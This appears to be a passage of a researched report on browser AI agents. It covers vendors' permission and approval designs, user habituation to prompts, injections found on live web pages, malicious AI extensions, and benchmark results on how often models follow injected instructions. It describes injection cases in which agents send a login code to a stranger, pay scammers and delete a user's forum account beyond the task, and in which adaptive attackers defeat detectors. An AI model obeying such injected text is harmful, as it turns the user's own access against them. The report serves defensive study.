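| ChatGPT extension | Asks about each new site | Reading browser history, uploading and downloading files | Uses sites where the user is already signed in |

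Assistants have different rules for purchases. Anthropic forbids Claude to buy anything. Gemini can fill a shopping cart but may ask the user to take over for the payment, while Copilot and Comet ask first and can then complete the purchase. Google warns that Gemini might still complete a purchase without permission by mistake, and holds the user responsible if it does.

Anthropic's list of prohibited actions includes "completing instructions from emails or web content", which is what an injection tries to make Claude do. Ordinary code can't enforce this ban, so it depends on the model and on the classifiers that monitor the model. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also prohibited all permanent deletions, but Claude can now make them if the user agrees.

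Most of the products also have a setting that removes many of the prompts. Copilot's "Light" level lets it act on most sites without asking, and the ChatGPT extension has a similar setting that OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk". Claude has two such settings. "Automatically approve", the default in its newer side panel, has software review each action and prompt the user only when needed. "Skip all approvals", formerly "Act without asking", has no automatic check. Anthropic still lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, but in this one the user is presumably asked only if Claude itself stops to request it.

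### Logins, passwords and files

Copilot can use the browser's cookies, so it is signed in wherever the user is. To avoid this, Microsoft suggests deleting all cookies or starting with a new browser profile, which has its own cookies. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* also recommends a separate profile, without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

ChatGPT's other two browsers start out separate from the user's own browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser doesn't use the tabs, cookies, saved passwords or existing logins from the user's own browser. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a similar separation. Until the user signs in to something, an agent in a fresh browser has no ambient authority over the user's accounts, so an injection can do much less. In the cloud browser, a login persists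 for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, and a user who signed in to check one bill may have forgotten about it by the next task.

Several vendors keep passwords away from the model. In the cloud browser, a second model checks the password request for signs of phishing, and the user then types the password into a form that sends it directly to the remote browser. The agent can still use the account once the user has signed in, so these measures protect the password better than they protect the contents of the account, such as email.

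Blocking categories of sites doesn't protect the mailbox either. Claude can't open adult or known piracy sites, and Edge can keep Copilot away from adult content and gambling. These blocks make the agent less likely to open a hostile page, but the attack on Comet began with a comment on Reddit. Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) presented Copilot's list of approved sites as its most basic protection against untrusted input, but an approved site can also carry text written by an attacker.

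Comet's read-only level is more useful because it lets the assistant see a site without acting on it. But settings for individual domains override the general one. Perplexity says the assistant can still act on a bank's site if the user has turned it off in the general setting but left the bank's domain on full control.

Assistants also differ in their access to files on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's Chrome store listing for *ChatGPT*, updated on 2 December 2026, the extension can use the local file system if the user has connected it, and always asks before uploading or downloading. Claude asks before downloading a file, and Anthropic forbids it to modify system files.

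### What administrators can decide

Organisations can set limits that don't depend on an employee reading an approval prompt. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, an administrator can switch the extension off, restrict it to approved sites or block particular ones. Anthropic recommends starting with a short list of approved sites. The extension's connection to 1Password is off until an administrator enables it. For Copilot at work, Microsoft leaves the choice of sites to the administrator, and an organisation's data-loss prevention rules can stop Copilot from reading protected pages.

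OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes the most detailed controls. An administrator can allow a site but forbid uploads to it, and an employee's approval can't override the restriction. This would stop an agent from attaching a confidential file on an allowed site, but not from typing the file's contents into a message there.

### What an approval covers

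An approval may cover a single click or everything the agent does on a site from then on. OpenAI defines the options most clearly. An ordinary website approval lasts for either one turn, meaning the agent's work in response to one user message, or one thread, meaning the whole conversation. If the organisation permits it, an employee can also save an approval for a site, or for a capability, such as uploading, on all sites. Saved capability approvals can include browser history, uploads and downloads, even though OpenAI promises in its store listing that ChatGPT will always ask about these three.

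In manual mode, Claude's newer side panel offers two approval options in the same dialogue: "Allow this time only", which covers one action, and "Allow all for this website", which covers everything on the site except a few protected steps, such as downloading a file. In the older panel, Claude first writes a plan that names the sites it will use and its approach to the task. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works without asking again unless it reaches a sensitive step or wants to depart from the plan.

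Permission to use a site needn't include permission for everything the agent might do there. In OpenAI's cloud browser, a user who has allowed a travel site still has to confirm a booking.

An approval prompt for new sites is easy to enforce, because ordinary code can compare the host in the address with a list of approved hosts and make the agent wait for the user's answer. A prompt for consequential actions is harder to enforce, because a button marked "Continue" may load the next page or make a payment. Often a model has to judge which it will do, and Google promises only that Gemini "aims to ask" before such actions.

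What a prompt shows the user matters as much. A prompt about a site shows where the agent is going, but can't show what it will type there later. For apps connected to ChatGPT, the prompt names the app and describes the proposed action, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Claude itself writes the plan of what it will do, so an injection that has misled the model may affect the plan too. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft don't specify in their guides whether a confirmation shows the full text of a message and its recipient. OpenAI's Safe Url, by contrast, can show the user the information that is about to be sent.

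The user may also never see the prompt. OpenAI's Auto-review is a separate agent that answers approval requests in the user's place, including requests to open a new website. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". An administrator can turn it off for browsing.

### One inbox, three kinds of approval

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to summarise twenty unread emails. One of them contains an injected instruction to find a login code in another message and email it to a stranger, and the agent follows it.

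When the assistant asks for approval by site, the user approves the webmail site at the start. The assistant then reads the messages, finds the code and sends it without another prompt, because all three steps happen on that site. The user understands the prompt and reasonably approves it, but the approval also covers a step that the summary didn't need.

If the agent needs approval for each action, it has to ask before it sends the message, but also before it opens each email and returns to the list, so the user sees about forty harmless prompts besides the one for sending. An attentive user can refuse if that prompt shows the stranger's address and the code, but has little information to judge by if it mentions only pressing a button. In Claude's newer panel, the user might also have tired of the prompts by the fifth email and chosen "Allow all for this website", which replaces approval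 for each action with approval by site.

Under approval by task, the user accepts a plan to read and summarize the unread mail. Sending a message isn't part of the plan, so the agent should stop and ask. This works well for a narrow request, but if the user had asked the agent to "deal with" the inbox, the plan would have included sending replies, and a message to the stranger might have passed as one of them. Someone or something still has to judge whether each message fits the plan.

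The outcome also depends on whether the vendor requires separate confirmation for sending. Google and Microsoft both do, so Gemini and Copilot should ask under any of the three arrangements. Anthropic's list of actions that always need permission doesn't include sending. It does include sensitive information, which might cover a login code, but Claude would first have to recognise the code as sensitive. OpenAI requires confirmation in the cloud browser for actions that are hard to reverse or create a real-world commitment. Its examples are bookings and payments, but a sent email is also hard to reverse.

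Approval by site can also fail to cover an agent reading the user's email. According to Google's *Get started with Gemini in Chrome*, Gemini's side panel connects to Gmail, Calendar and Drive as well as to open tabs. An agent with such a connection can get the messages without opening the webmail site, so a rule about websites wouldn't apply.

Comet's read-only level would suit the summary best. The agent could read the mail the user had opened but couldn't send anything from the mail site. However, it could still type the code into another site where it had full control.

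### Do users read the prompts?

Without an approval prompt, the agent in this example would send the code silently, and the user might learn of it weeks later or never. A prompt gives the user a chance to stop it. Claude's settings also include a history of permissions, and Copilot saves screenshots of its work with the conversation. These records can help someone find out what happened, although a record of an approval doesn't show that the person understood it.

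Most published figures on how people answer approval prompts come from programming assistants, which ask before running commands on a computer and whose vendors have data from many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

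Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure alone doesn't establish that, because if nearly all requests are harmless, a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it examines in the company's own use, a high rate that can't be due to boredom.

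Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation.

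The testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result while making its automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. More people can understand "Send this message to this address?" than a question about a shell command, so a browser prompt that shows the address may do better than 13.6%, though one that hides it could easily do worse.

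Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the assistant not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users had written rules so broad that the agent could run almost any program without asking. Some of these people would probably have been safer with fewer prompts, because they might have left the checks on.

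People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, but only 3% of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections were probably about how to do the work, not security, but a person who sends back a plan has at least read some of it. This is one reason to ask for approval by task, provided the software then keeps the agent within the approved plan.

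Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the prompt describes it wrongly. LayerX changed the wording on a page so that a harmful action looked harmless to Claude, and an approval prompt based on Claude's description would have made it look harmless to the user too. The security company Zenity has reported an attack that approval prompts did not stop. Prompts also protect the user only if the user is the one answering them, and as late as July a script could start a task in Claude in Chrome with a click.

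Replacing the user with an automatic reviewer avoids the problem of boredom, but the reviewer must still determine what an earlier approval covers. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user had authorised, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the action as covered by something the user had said or approved earlier. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

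## Have real attackers used these methods?

Researchers staged almost all of the attacks described so far, usually on their own accounts and test pages. Outside these tests, many live websites contain text written to manipulate AI systems, and browser stores have offered malicious extensions with hundreds of thousands of users. But none of the studies below documents a confirmed case of an assistant obeying a stranger's instructions and harming its user.

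### Injected text on live websites

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials, news stories and other pages that only quoted such phrases. This removed more than half of the matches and left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

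Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. These figures are a minimum because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording, most other languages and text inside images. The archive also lacks most pages behind a login, and it wouldn't reveal a site that shows its injection only to AI agents.

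| Aim | Injections | Share | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | Produce random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | 27% | Don't reuse this page or train on it |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% | Include a particular word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | Drop the current task for another one |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 10% | Promote a product or give only good reviews |
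| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some injections had several aims. Khodayari and colleagues have no category for pranks and class disruption as offensive. But 8,469 of the disruptive injections were only requests for useless output, and many could be jokes or a site owner's attempt to frustrate programs that copy the site. Another 157 were attempts to make the system run a command, such as one that deletes a database. Of the 13 attempts at theft, nine targeted the AI system's own standing instructions, so at most four targeted anything that might belong to a user.

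In the Common Crawl pages, site operators wrote about 81% of the injections. People who posted material such as job advertisements on someone else's site wrote 18%, and visitors leaving comments wrote less than 2%. Brave's attack on Comet, which began with a Reddit comment, resembles this rarest kind. But the share for comments is probably too low, because Common Crawl leaves out most of social media, where users write nearly everything.

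Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 8% of runs when they received plain text, which lacked the formatting that would have revealed that a sentence was invisible to human readers. A model that followed an injection might switch to German, for example. The models couldn't access a mailbox or send anything, so these runs don't show that any of the injections could have harmed a user.

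Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive, used its Gemini model to sort the matches, and had people check the results. It found pranks, requests to add useful context to summaries, search manipulation, attempts to keep AI agents away, and small numbers of attempts to steal data or delete files. It didn't publish the share of each. Its example of attempted data theft was a website author's experiment. Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

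Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the starting number, so readers can't tell whether the increase was a few pages or thousands. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker who controls them and attackers are using AI to automate their work.

### Attempts at fraud

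Unit 42 found a more threatening mix of injections in data from its company's security systems. About 29% were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14% to destroy data, and 9.5% to get past automated content moderation. Search manipulation accounted for about 8% and unauthorised payments for about 6%. These shares aren't comparable with those of Khodayari and colleagues, since a security company's systems are likely to encounter more malicious pages than a general archive does. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it counted.

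Unit 42's most elaborate example was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the ad, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an ad-checking system in actual use.

Another page in Unit 42's collection contained instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. The same website is one of ten that Sewani describes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an article from the security company Forcepoint, so adding the totals from the two lists would count it twice. Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the article shows only the injected text and gives no evidence that an assistant acted on it. One of the ten pages contains a request for a secret key and an instruction not to reveal a "flag",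 the usual name for the prize in a hacking competition, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes a scam that comes closer to a working fraud. The attacker built a website with documentation for a fake software library and filled it with search terms so that a programming agent looking for help might find it. Hidden text on the site presented a $3 licence as the solution to an error. Zscaler tested the scam in a sandbox with no real money, using an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit. The agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models tested.

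The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than this scam asked for, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right size could have come from a person rather than an AI assistant, because the site offered the same licence to human visitors. The results, which Zscaler calls "measurable real-world impact", show that some models would fall for a live scam, but not that anyone lost money to it.

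Zscaler also tested a fake version of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the site instructed AI systems to recommend it as the genuine one. When Zscaler included the real site among the pages, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. A user whose assistant made this mistake might connect a wallet to the fake site.

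### Extensions that copied AI conversations

The evidence for malicious extensions is stronger, because researchers have found them in official stores and examined what they do with users' data. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* describes two Chrome extensions that copied users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, along with the addresses of all open tabs, and sent them to the attackers every 30 minutes. Both imitated a legitimate AI sidebar from AITOPIA. They asked users for permission to collect anonymous usage data and then took complete conversations.

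The two extensions had more than 900,000 downloads between them. According to Security Boulevard's *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025), the larger one had over 600,000 users and carried Google's "Featured" badge, which many people would take as a sign of safety. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats* reports that neither is still in the Chrome store.

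In December 2025, Koi reported similar copying by Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension that promised privacy and had more than six million Chrome users. An update in July had added the copying, so existing users received it automatically.

LayerX's *AiFrame* describes a campaign of 30 extensions that posed as AI assistants, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and reached more than 260,000 users. The extensions took text from the pages people were viewing, and 15 had code for reading Gmail messages. LayerX doesn't report that they copied conversations from the real assistants' websites. Each extension loaded its interface from the operator's server, so the operator could change what the extension did without sending an update through Chrome's store.

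Several of the 30 extensions were also "Featured". The store removed one on 6 February 2025, but an identical copy appeared under a new name two weeks later and gained 50,000 installations.

OX Security, Koi and LayerX all describe extensions that copied text, but none reports an extension giving an assistant a command. BragJack did take control of agents, but it was a research demonstration (Ofonagoro, 2026, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*). The copying cases show that attackers have repeatedly got malicious extensions into users' browsers, on a large scale and through the official store. This weakens the objection that such demonstrations assume a malicious extension is already installed.

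Extensions that copied chats from ChatGPT's page already had the access that Man-in-the-Prompt needs. Their operators may have had no reason to inject prompts, because the conversations they copied can already contain company secrets and personal details. Copying also leaves no trace in the chat, whereas a user might notice an unexpected request.

For *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025), researchers at Palo Alto Networks examined 5,551 extensions with AI-related names or descriptions that had appeared in Chrome's store between January and mid-September 2025. They found 154 malicious ones that nobody had reported before, about one in 36. An extension can also become malicious after years of legitimate use. The paper mentions The Great Suspender, a popular extension whose developer sold it to someone who then added malicious code. It also mentions attackers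 who used phishing to take over developers' accounts.

The closest case to an attacker commanding an agent is one of 18 high-risk extensions that Unit 42 reported to Google. The extension claimed to let AI control the browser, and its store listing promised that the user's data would never leave the browser. Once the user pressed "Connect", it opened a persistent connection to a remote server, which could send it more than 30 kinds of command. The server's operator could take screenshots, fill in forms and run code on any site where the user was logged in.

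This gave the operator much the same power as controlling a browser agent would, but the extension acted directly, so it didn't need to deceive an assistant. Its AI theme gave users a plausible reason to grant such broad permissions. Unit 42 doesn't identify anyone harmed by it. Google removed some of the 18 extensions and warned the owners of the others.

### Why a real case would be hard to recognise

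Public incident records don't fill the gap in evidence, because anyone counting their entries can end up counting a researcher's demonstration as an attack on the public. The OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches*, an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, covers work that Zenity presented at the Black Hat security conference. In Zenity's demonstration, a hijacked browser agent sent spam to WhatsApp contacts. The monitor's automatically generated explanation describes this as a proof of concept but also states that "the harm is realized, not just potential".

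The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 isn't evidence of confused deputies either, because an AI agent that an attacker runs to break into a company's systems is under the attacker's control from the start.

An attack that redirected a user's own assistant would leave few distinctive traces. Suppose an agent in a user's browser finds a login code in the mailbox and emails it to a stranger. The requests reach the mail service from the user's computer, with the user's cookie, so the service records that the user opened one message and sent another. If the stranger then takes over an account, an investigator would probably suspect phishing or a reused password first. The sent message may also be gone, because an attacker could make the assistant delete it, as LayerX's test extension did with Claude.

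A web fetch tool can leave even less evidence on the user's side, because the request that carries the data usually goes out from the vendor's servers. To establish what happened, an investigator would need a record of the assistant's actions and a copy of the page as it was when the assistant read it, since the page may have changed. When Khodayari and colleagues rechecked the injections placed in page elements such as paragraphs, most of them hidden from readers, about a third were gone by January 2026.

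Security companies also have trouble telling which injections succeed. Unit 42 has limited information about this, so it grades injections by what the attacker intended. Injections are also hard to find because, as Sewani points out, the phrases that reveal an attack also appear in articles warning about it. Unit 42's own article opens by telling AI agents not to follow the examples in it, and a simple scanner could easily mistake that notice for an injection.

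The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that there are none. The scans of public pages are better evidence of what attackers were attempting, because they can find injected text whether or not it works. They suggest that few people were using ordinary websites to steal users' data in late 2025. The scans don't cover injections sent to chosen targets by email or in shared documents, which web archives don't collect. They also cover a time when few people used browser agents. Khodayari and colleagues' pages date from October 2025, the month OpenAI launched Atlas.

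## How often do current models follow injected instructions?

Results vary widely across the tests described so far. Models followed real injections in 1.6% of Khodayari and colleagues' runs, while Hossen's agents acted on a page's note in all 73 runs. Some of this gap comes from the models, but much of it comes from how researchers set up a test and what they count as a success.

### What an attack success rate counts

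Researchers don't all calculate attack success rates the same way. If an attacker makes 100 attempts in one scenario and one works, the success rate is 1% when counted by attempt but 100% when counted by scenario. Success may mean that stolen data reached the attacker, or only that the model began to follow the injected instruction.

The rate also depends on the attacker. A fixed attacker uses the same text every time, while an adaptive attacker revises the text after seeing how the agent responds. Finally, the rate depends on whether the vendor tests the model alone or with the product's safeguards, such as classifiers that scan incoming pages.

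These choices can greatly change the results for a single model. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment in early 2026, none of 200 attempts worked, even without safeguards. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

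### Anthropic's browser results since 2025

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic cautioned that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

As of July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had followed injected instructions in none of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, which cited the model's system card (the vendor's report on its tests of a new model). In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card.

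The true rate could be above zero even with a score of zero. If attacks worked in 1% of scenarios like these, a test of 129 would still produce no successes about 27% of the time. The result is good evidence against a rate much above 2%, but only for attacks similar to the ones Anthropic used. The scenarios may also have changed since 2025, so the size of Claude's improvement is less certain than the improvement itself.

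A benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan shows the same trend. It tests prompt injection in general, not only in browsers, and gives the attacker 15 attempts. The attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. It was 2.6% for Mythos 5, which had the best result when it came out in June. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Anthropic's cheapest models have improved too, with Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

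None of this shows whether Claude is safer than ChatGPT or Gemini. Comparing them would require testing each model on the same scenarios, against the same attacker, with the same number of attempts.

### What repetition does to a small rate

Suppose an injection works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the injection worked 0.1% of the time, that chance would be about 10%.

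Real attempts aren't independent, because they often involve the same model reading much the same page. If an injection always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99, the average rate is 1%, but an attacker who repeats it 100 times in each scenario still succeeds in only one. Whenever some scenarios are more vulnerable than others, repeating an attack raises the chance of success by less than the formula predicts.

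The results for Opus 4.6 without safeguards fit this pattern. With a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt, eight independent attempts would have succeeded at least once about 79% of the time, but the actual attacker needed about 200 attempts to reach that rate.

The formula's 63% may be too low for an attacker who learns from each failure, because later attempts are stronger than the first. It may be too high for an attacker who repeats one injection.

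An attacker can also try one injection on many people. If 10,000 assistants read a page and each has a 1% chance of following its injected instructions, an average of 100 will follow them. The actual number could be close to zero or far above 100, because many of the assistants may run on the same model and so tend to respond the same way.

### MUZZLE: starting an attack and finishing it

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, February 2026) describes software that automatically searches for working injections. The researchers, from Northeastern University and Mozilla, tested it in a sandbox that imitated a code-hosting site, a forum, a marketplace and a database tool. The software observed an agent doing an ordinary task, chose text the agent had encountered that an outsider could have written, placed an injection there, and revised it after each failure.

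Syros and colleagues ran each combination of task, attacker's goal and agent five times. Their tables cover 100 runs. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 71 runs and completed it in 44. Either number could serve as an attack success rate, but only per run, not per injection, since the software could make several attempts within a run.

The gap between 71 and 44 came partly from agents that adopted the injected goal and then abandoned it. When the goal was to delete the user's forum account, an agent running on GPT-4o adopted it in all five runs but completed it in only one, while one running on GPT-4.1 adopted it in four runs and completed it in all four. GPT-4o often returned to the user's task partway through, especially when an action was irreversible.

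The agent's design mattered as well. One of the two agents tested, Agent-E, has one component that plans and another that operates the browser and reports only whether each step succeeded. Once an injection had misled the browser component, the planner couldn't see what that component was doing. With GPT-4o, Agent-E gave an outsider access to a code repository in four of five runs, while the other agent, BrowserUse, did so in two of five.

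In three runs, the agent did damage in an application that the user's task didn't involve. In one, the user had asked for help with a code repository, and the agent logged in to the forum with stored credentials and deleted the user's account there.

These results are for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B, which are well behind current models, so 44% is not an estimate of the risk with current models. But the distinction between adopting a goal and completing it applies to newer models too. A model that can finish longer tasks may be better at finishing an attacker's task once misled.

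### BrowseSafe++: injections from real pages

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test built mainly from injections that a working browser agent had encountered. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes Comet, and the others at Purdue and Rutgers universities. The test is therefore independent of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not of the browser agent industry.

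The dataset contains 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a page that the agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues kept the injection's wording and rewrote the rest of the page to protect people's privacy. Of these injections, 5,342 were on pages classed as shared documents and 651 on pages classed as email. Scans of public web archives largely miss both kinds of page.

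The collection probably leaves out the subtlest injections. Chen and colleagues started with pages that a classifier had flagged or that matched a list of suspicious phrases, then kept only those that three language models mostly agreed were attacks.

To measure how much an attacker gains by adapting, they ran seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks. An automated attacker started with the original injection and could revise it until an attack succeeded or it had made 64 attempts. The table compares its results with those expected from 64 independent attempts, which are calculated from the first attempt's success rate using the formula above.

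| Model | First attempt | 64 independent attempts (calculated) | Up to 64 adaptive attempts | Adaptive, goal needs only a changed answer | Adaptive, goal needs a change in an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
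| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 94% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

Sonnet 5 did much better than the formula predicts, because on most tasks it resisted every revised injection. GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections best of all seven models, but by revising the injections the attacker got past it on nearly two thirds of the tasks. A test with fixed injections would have ranked GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5, even though Sonnet 5 resists a persistent attacker better.

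The last column matters most for the confused deputy problem, because changing something in an application uses the user's authority. Injected instructions caused such changes much less often with Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, though even a rate of 8% is high for an agent with access to a mailbox. The user may not notice an attack, because the agent may still finish the task the user gave it. In a related test on Flash-Lite with a detector in place, the agent did so in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something.

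### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

Chen and colleagues also had 15 models attempt a task once on each test page and, separately, asked them whether the page contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had identified that injection as an attack in the separate test. A model's ability to detect attacks when asked is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will follow them while doing another task.

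GPT-6 Astra both identified and followed the injection on 1.6% of pages, GPT-5.5 on 2.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2.9%. Anthropic's models did so much more often, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 12.7%, Opus 5.5 at 15.8% and Sonnet 5 at 19.7%. The models may have followed more injections than these figures show, because the figures exclude injections that a model followed without identifying them.

These results look very different from Anthropic's browser results, probably in part because of the set-up. The agents in this test were told to carry out every step the request needed without pausing for confirmation, and were then told in a further message to complete everything that needed doing. A model that follows its user's orders closely might mistake an injected step for part of the job. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response had followed the injection, whereas in the adaptive test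 an attack succeeded only if it met conditions the researchers had fixed beforehand. Sonnet 5 followed only 2% of the original injections in the adaptive test.

The higher figures are still relevant because people do tell agents to get on with a task without asking questions, and several products have a setting for this. Anthropic's zero and this 15.8% apply to different conditions, and a user of Opus 5.5 could encounter either set of conditions.

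### How page format and language affect detectors

A browser agent may receive a page as HTML (its source code), Markdown (simplified text), an accessibility tree (the outline that browsers provide for screen readers) or a screenshot. Chen and colleagues prepared all four versions of every page and checked that each contained the injection.

The format still affected which injections the models detected. When the pages were in Markdown, detection fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for injections that tried to change the agent's role or preferences, or that offered it a tool, but by only 4 points for those that openly told the agent to ignore its instructions. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, caught 74% of attacks in its best text format and 88% when a warning in any of the three formats counted as a detection.

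Some models were worse at detecting attacks in screenshots than in text. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, fell from 78 on its best text format to 38 on screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell only from 83 to 79. A detector that works on text can therefore fail when used with an agent that works from screenshots.

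There is less evidence on how language affects detection. Chen and colleagues recorded the languages of each page and injection but published no detection rates by language. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection shared no language with its page, most often because an English injection was placed on a non-English page. This mismatch might make an injection easier to detect. English appears in 34,457 of the injections and Japanese in only 85, so the overall scores could hide poor performance on Japanese injections.

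False alarms are a problem in every format. GPT-6 Astra scored best among the general models but wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless pages. Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only about 4% but missed more attacks. Chen and colleagues also trained two small detectors, called BrowseSafe-Guard. The text version caught about 98% of attacks in HTML and wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages, at about a hundredth of the cost of the cheapest frontier model. Its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, which gave it an advantage.

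Even a 1.35% false-alarm rate is high on the open web, where injections are rare. Half the pages in this test contained an injection, but Khodayari and colleagues found injections in only one page in 124,000. At that frequency, the detector would raise roughly 1,700 false alarms for every real injection. The pages that people send agents to may well be riskier than the average archived page, but most of the warnings would still be wrong.

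### Adaptive attackers against published defences

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their adaptive attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Chen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a defence that resists fixed attacks may not resist an attacker who adjusts to it.

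A year later, they got similar results with their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. They placed it in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so that the agent received a notice instead of any page the detector flagged. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections.

| Measure | Flash-Lite alone | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success, up to 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
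| Attack success, up to 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| User's task completed, no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

With the detector, an attacker needed about 17 attempts on average instead of 10, counting each failed attack as 64 attempts. Someone who can't see how the agent responded might never make that many. But against a patient attacker, the detector lowered the success rate by only nine points, and it also lowered the user's task completion rate by almost seven points. Nearly all the successful attacks were on pages that the detector had let through.

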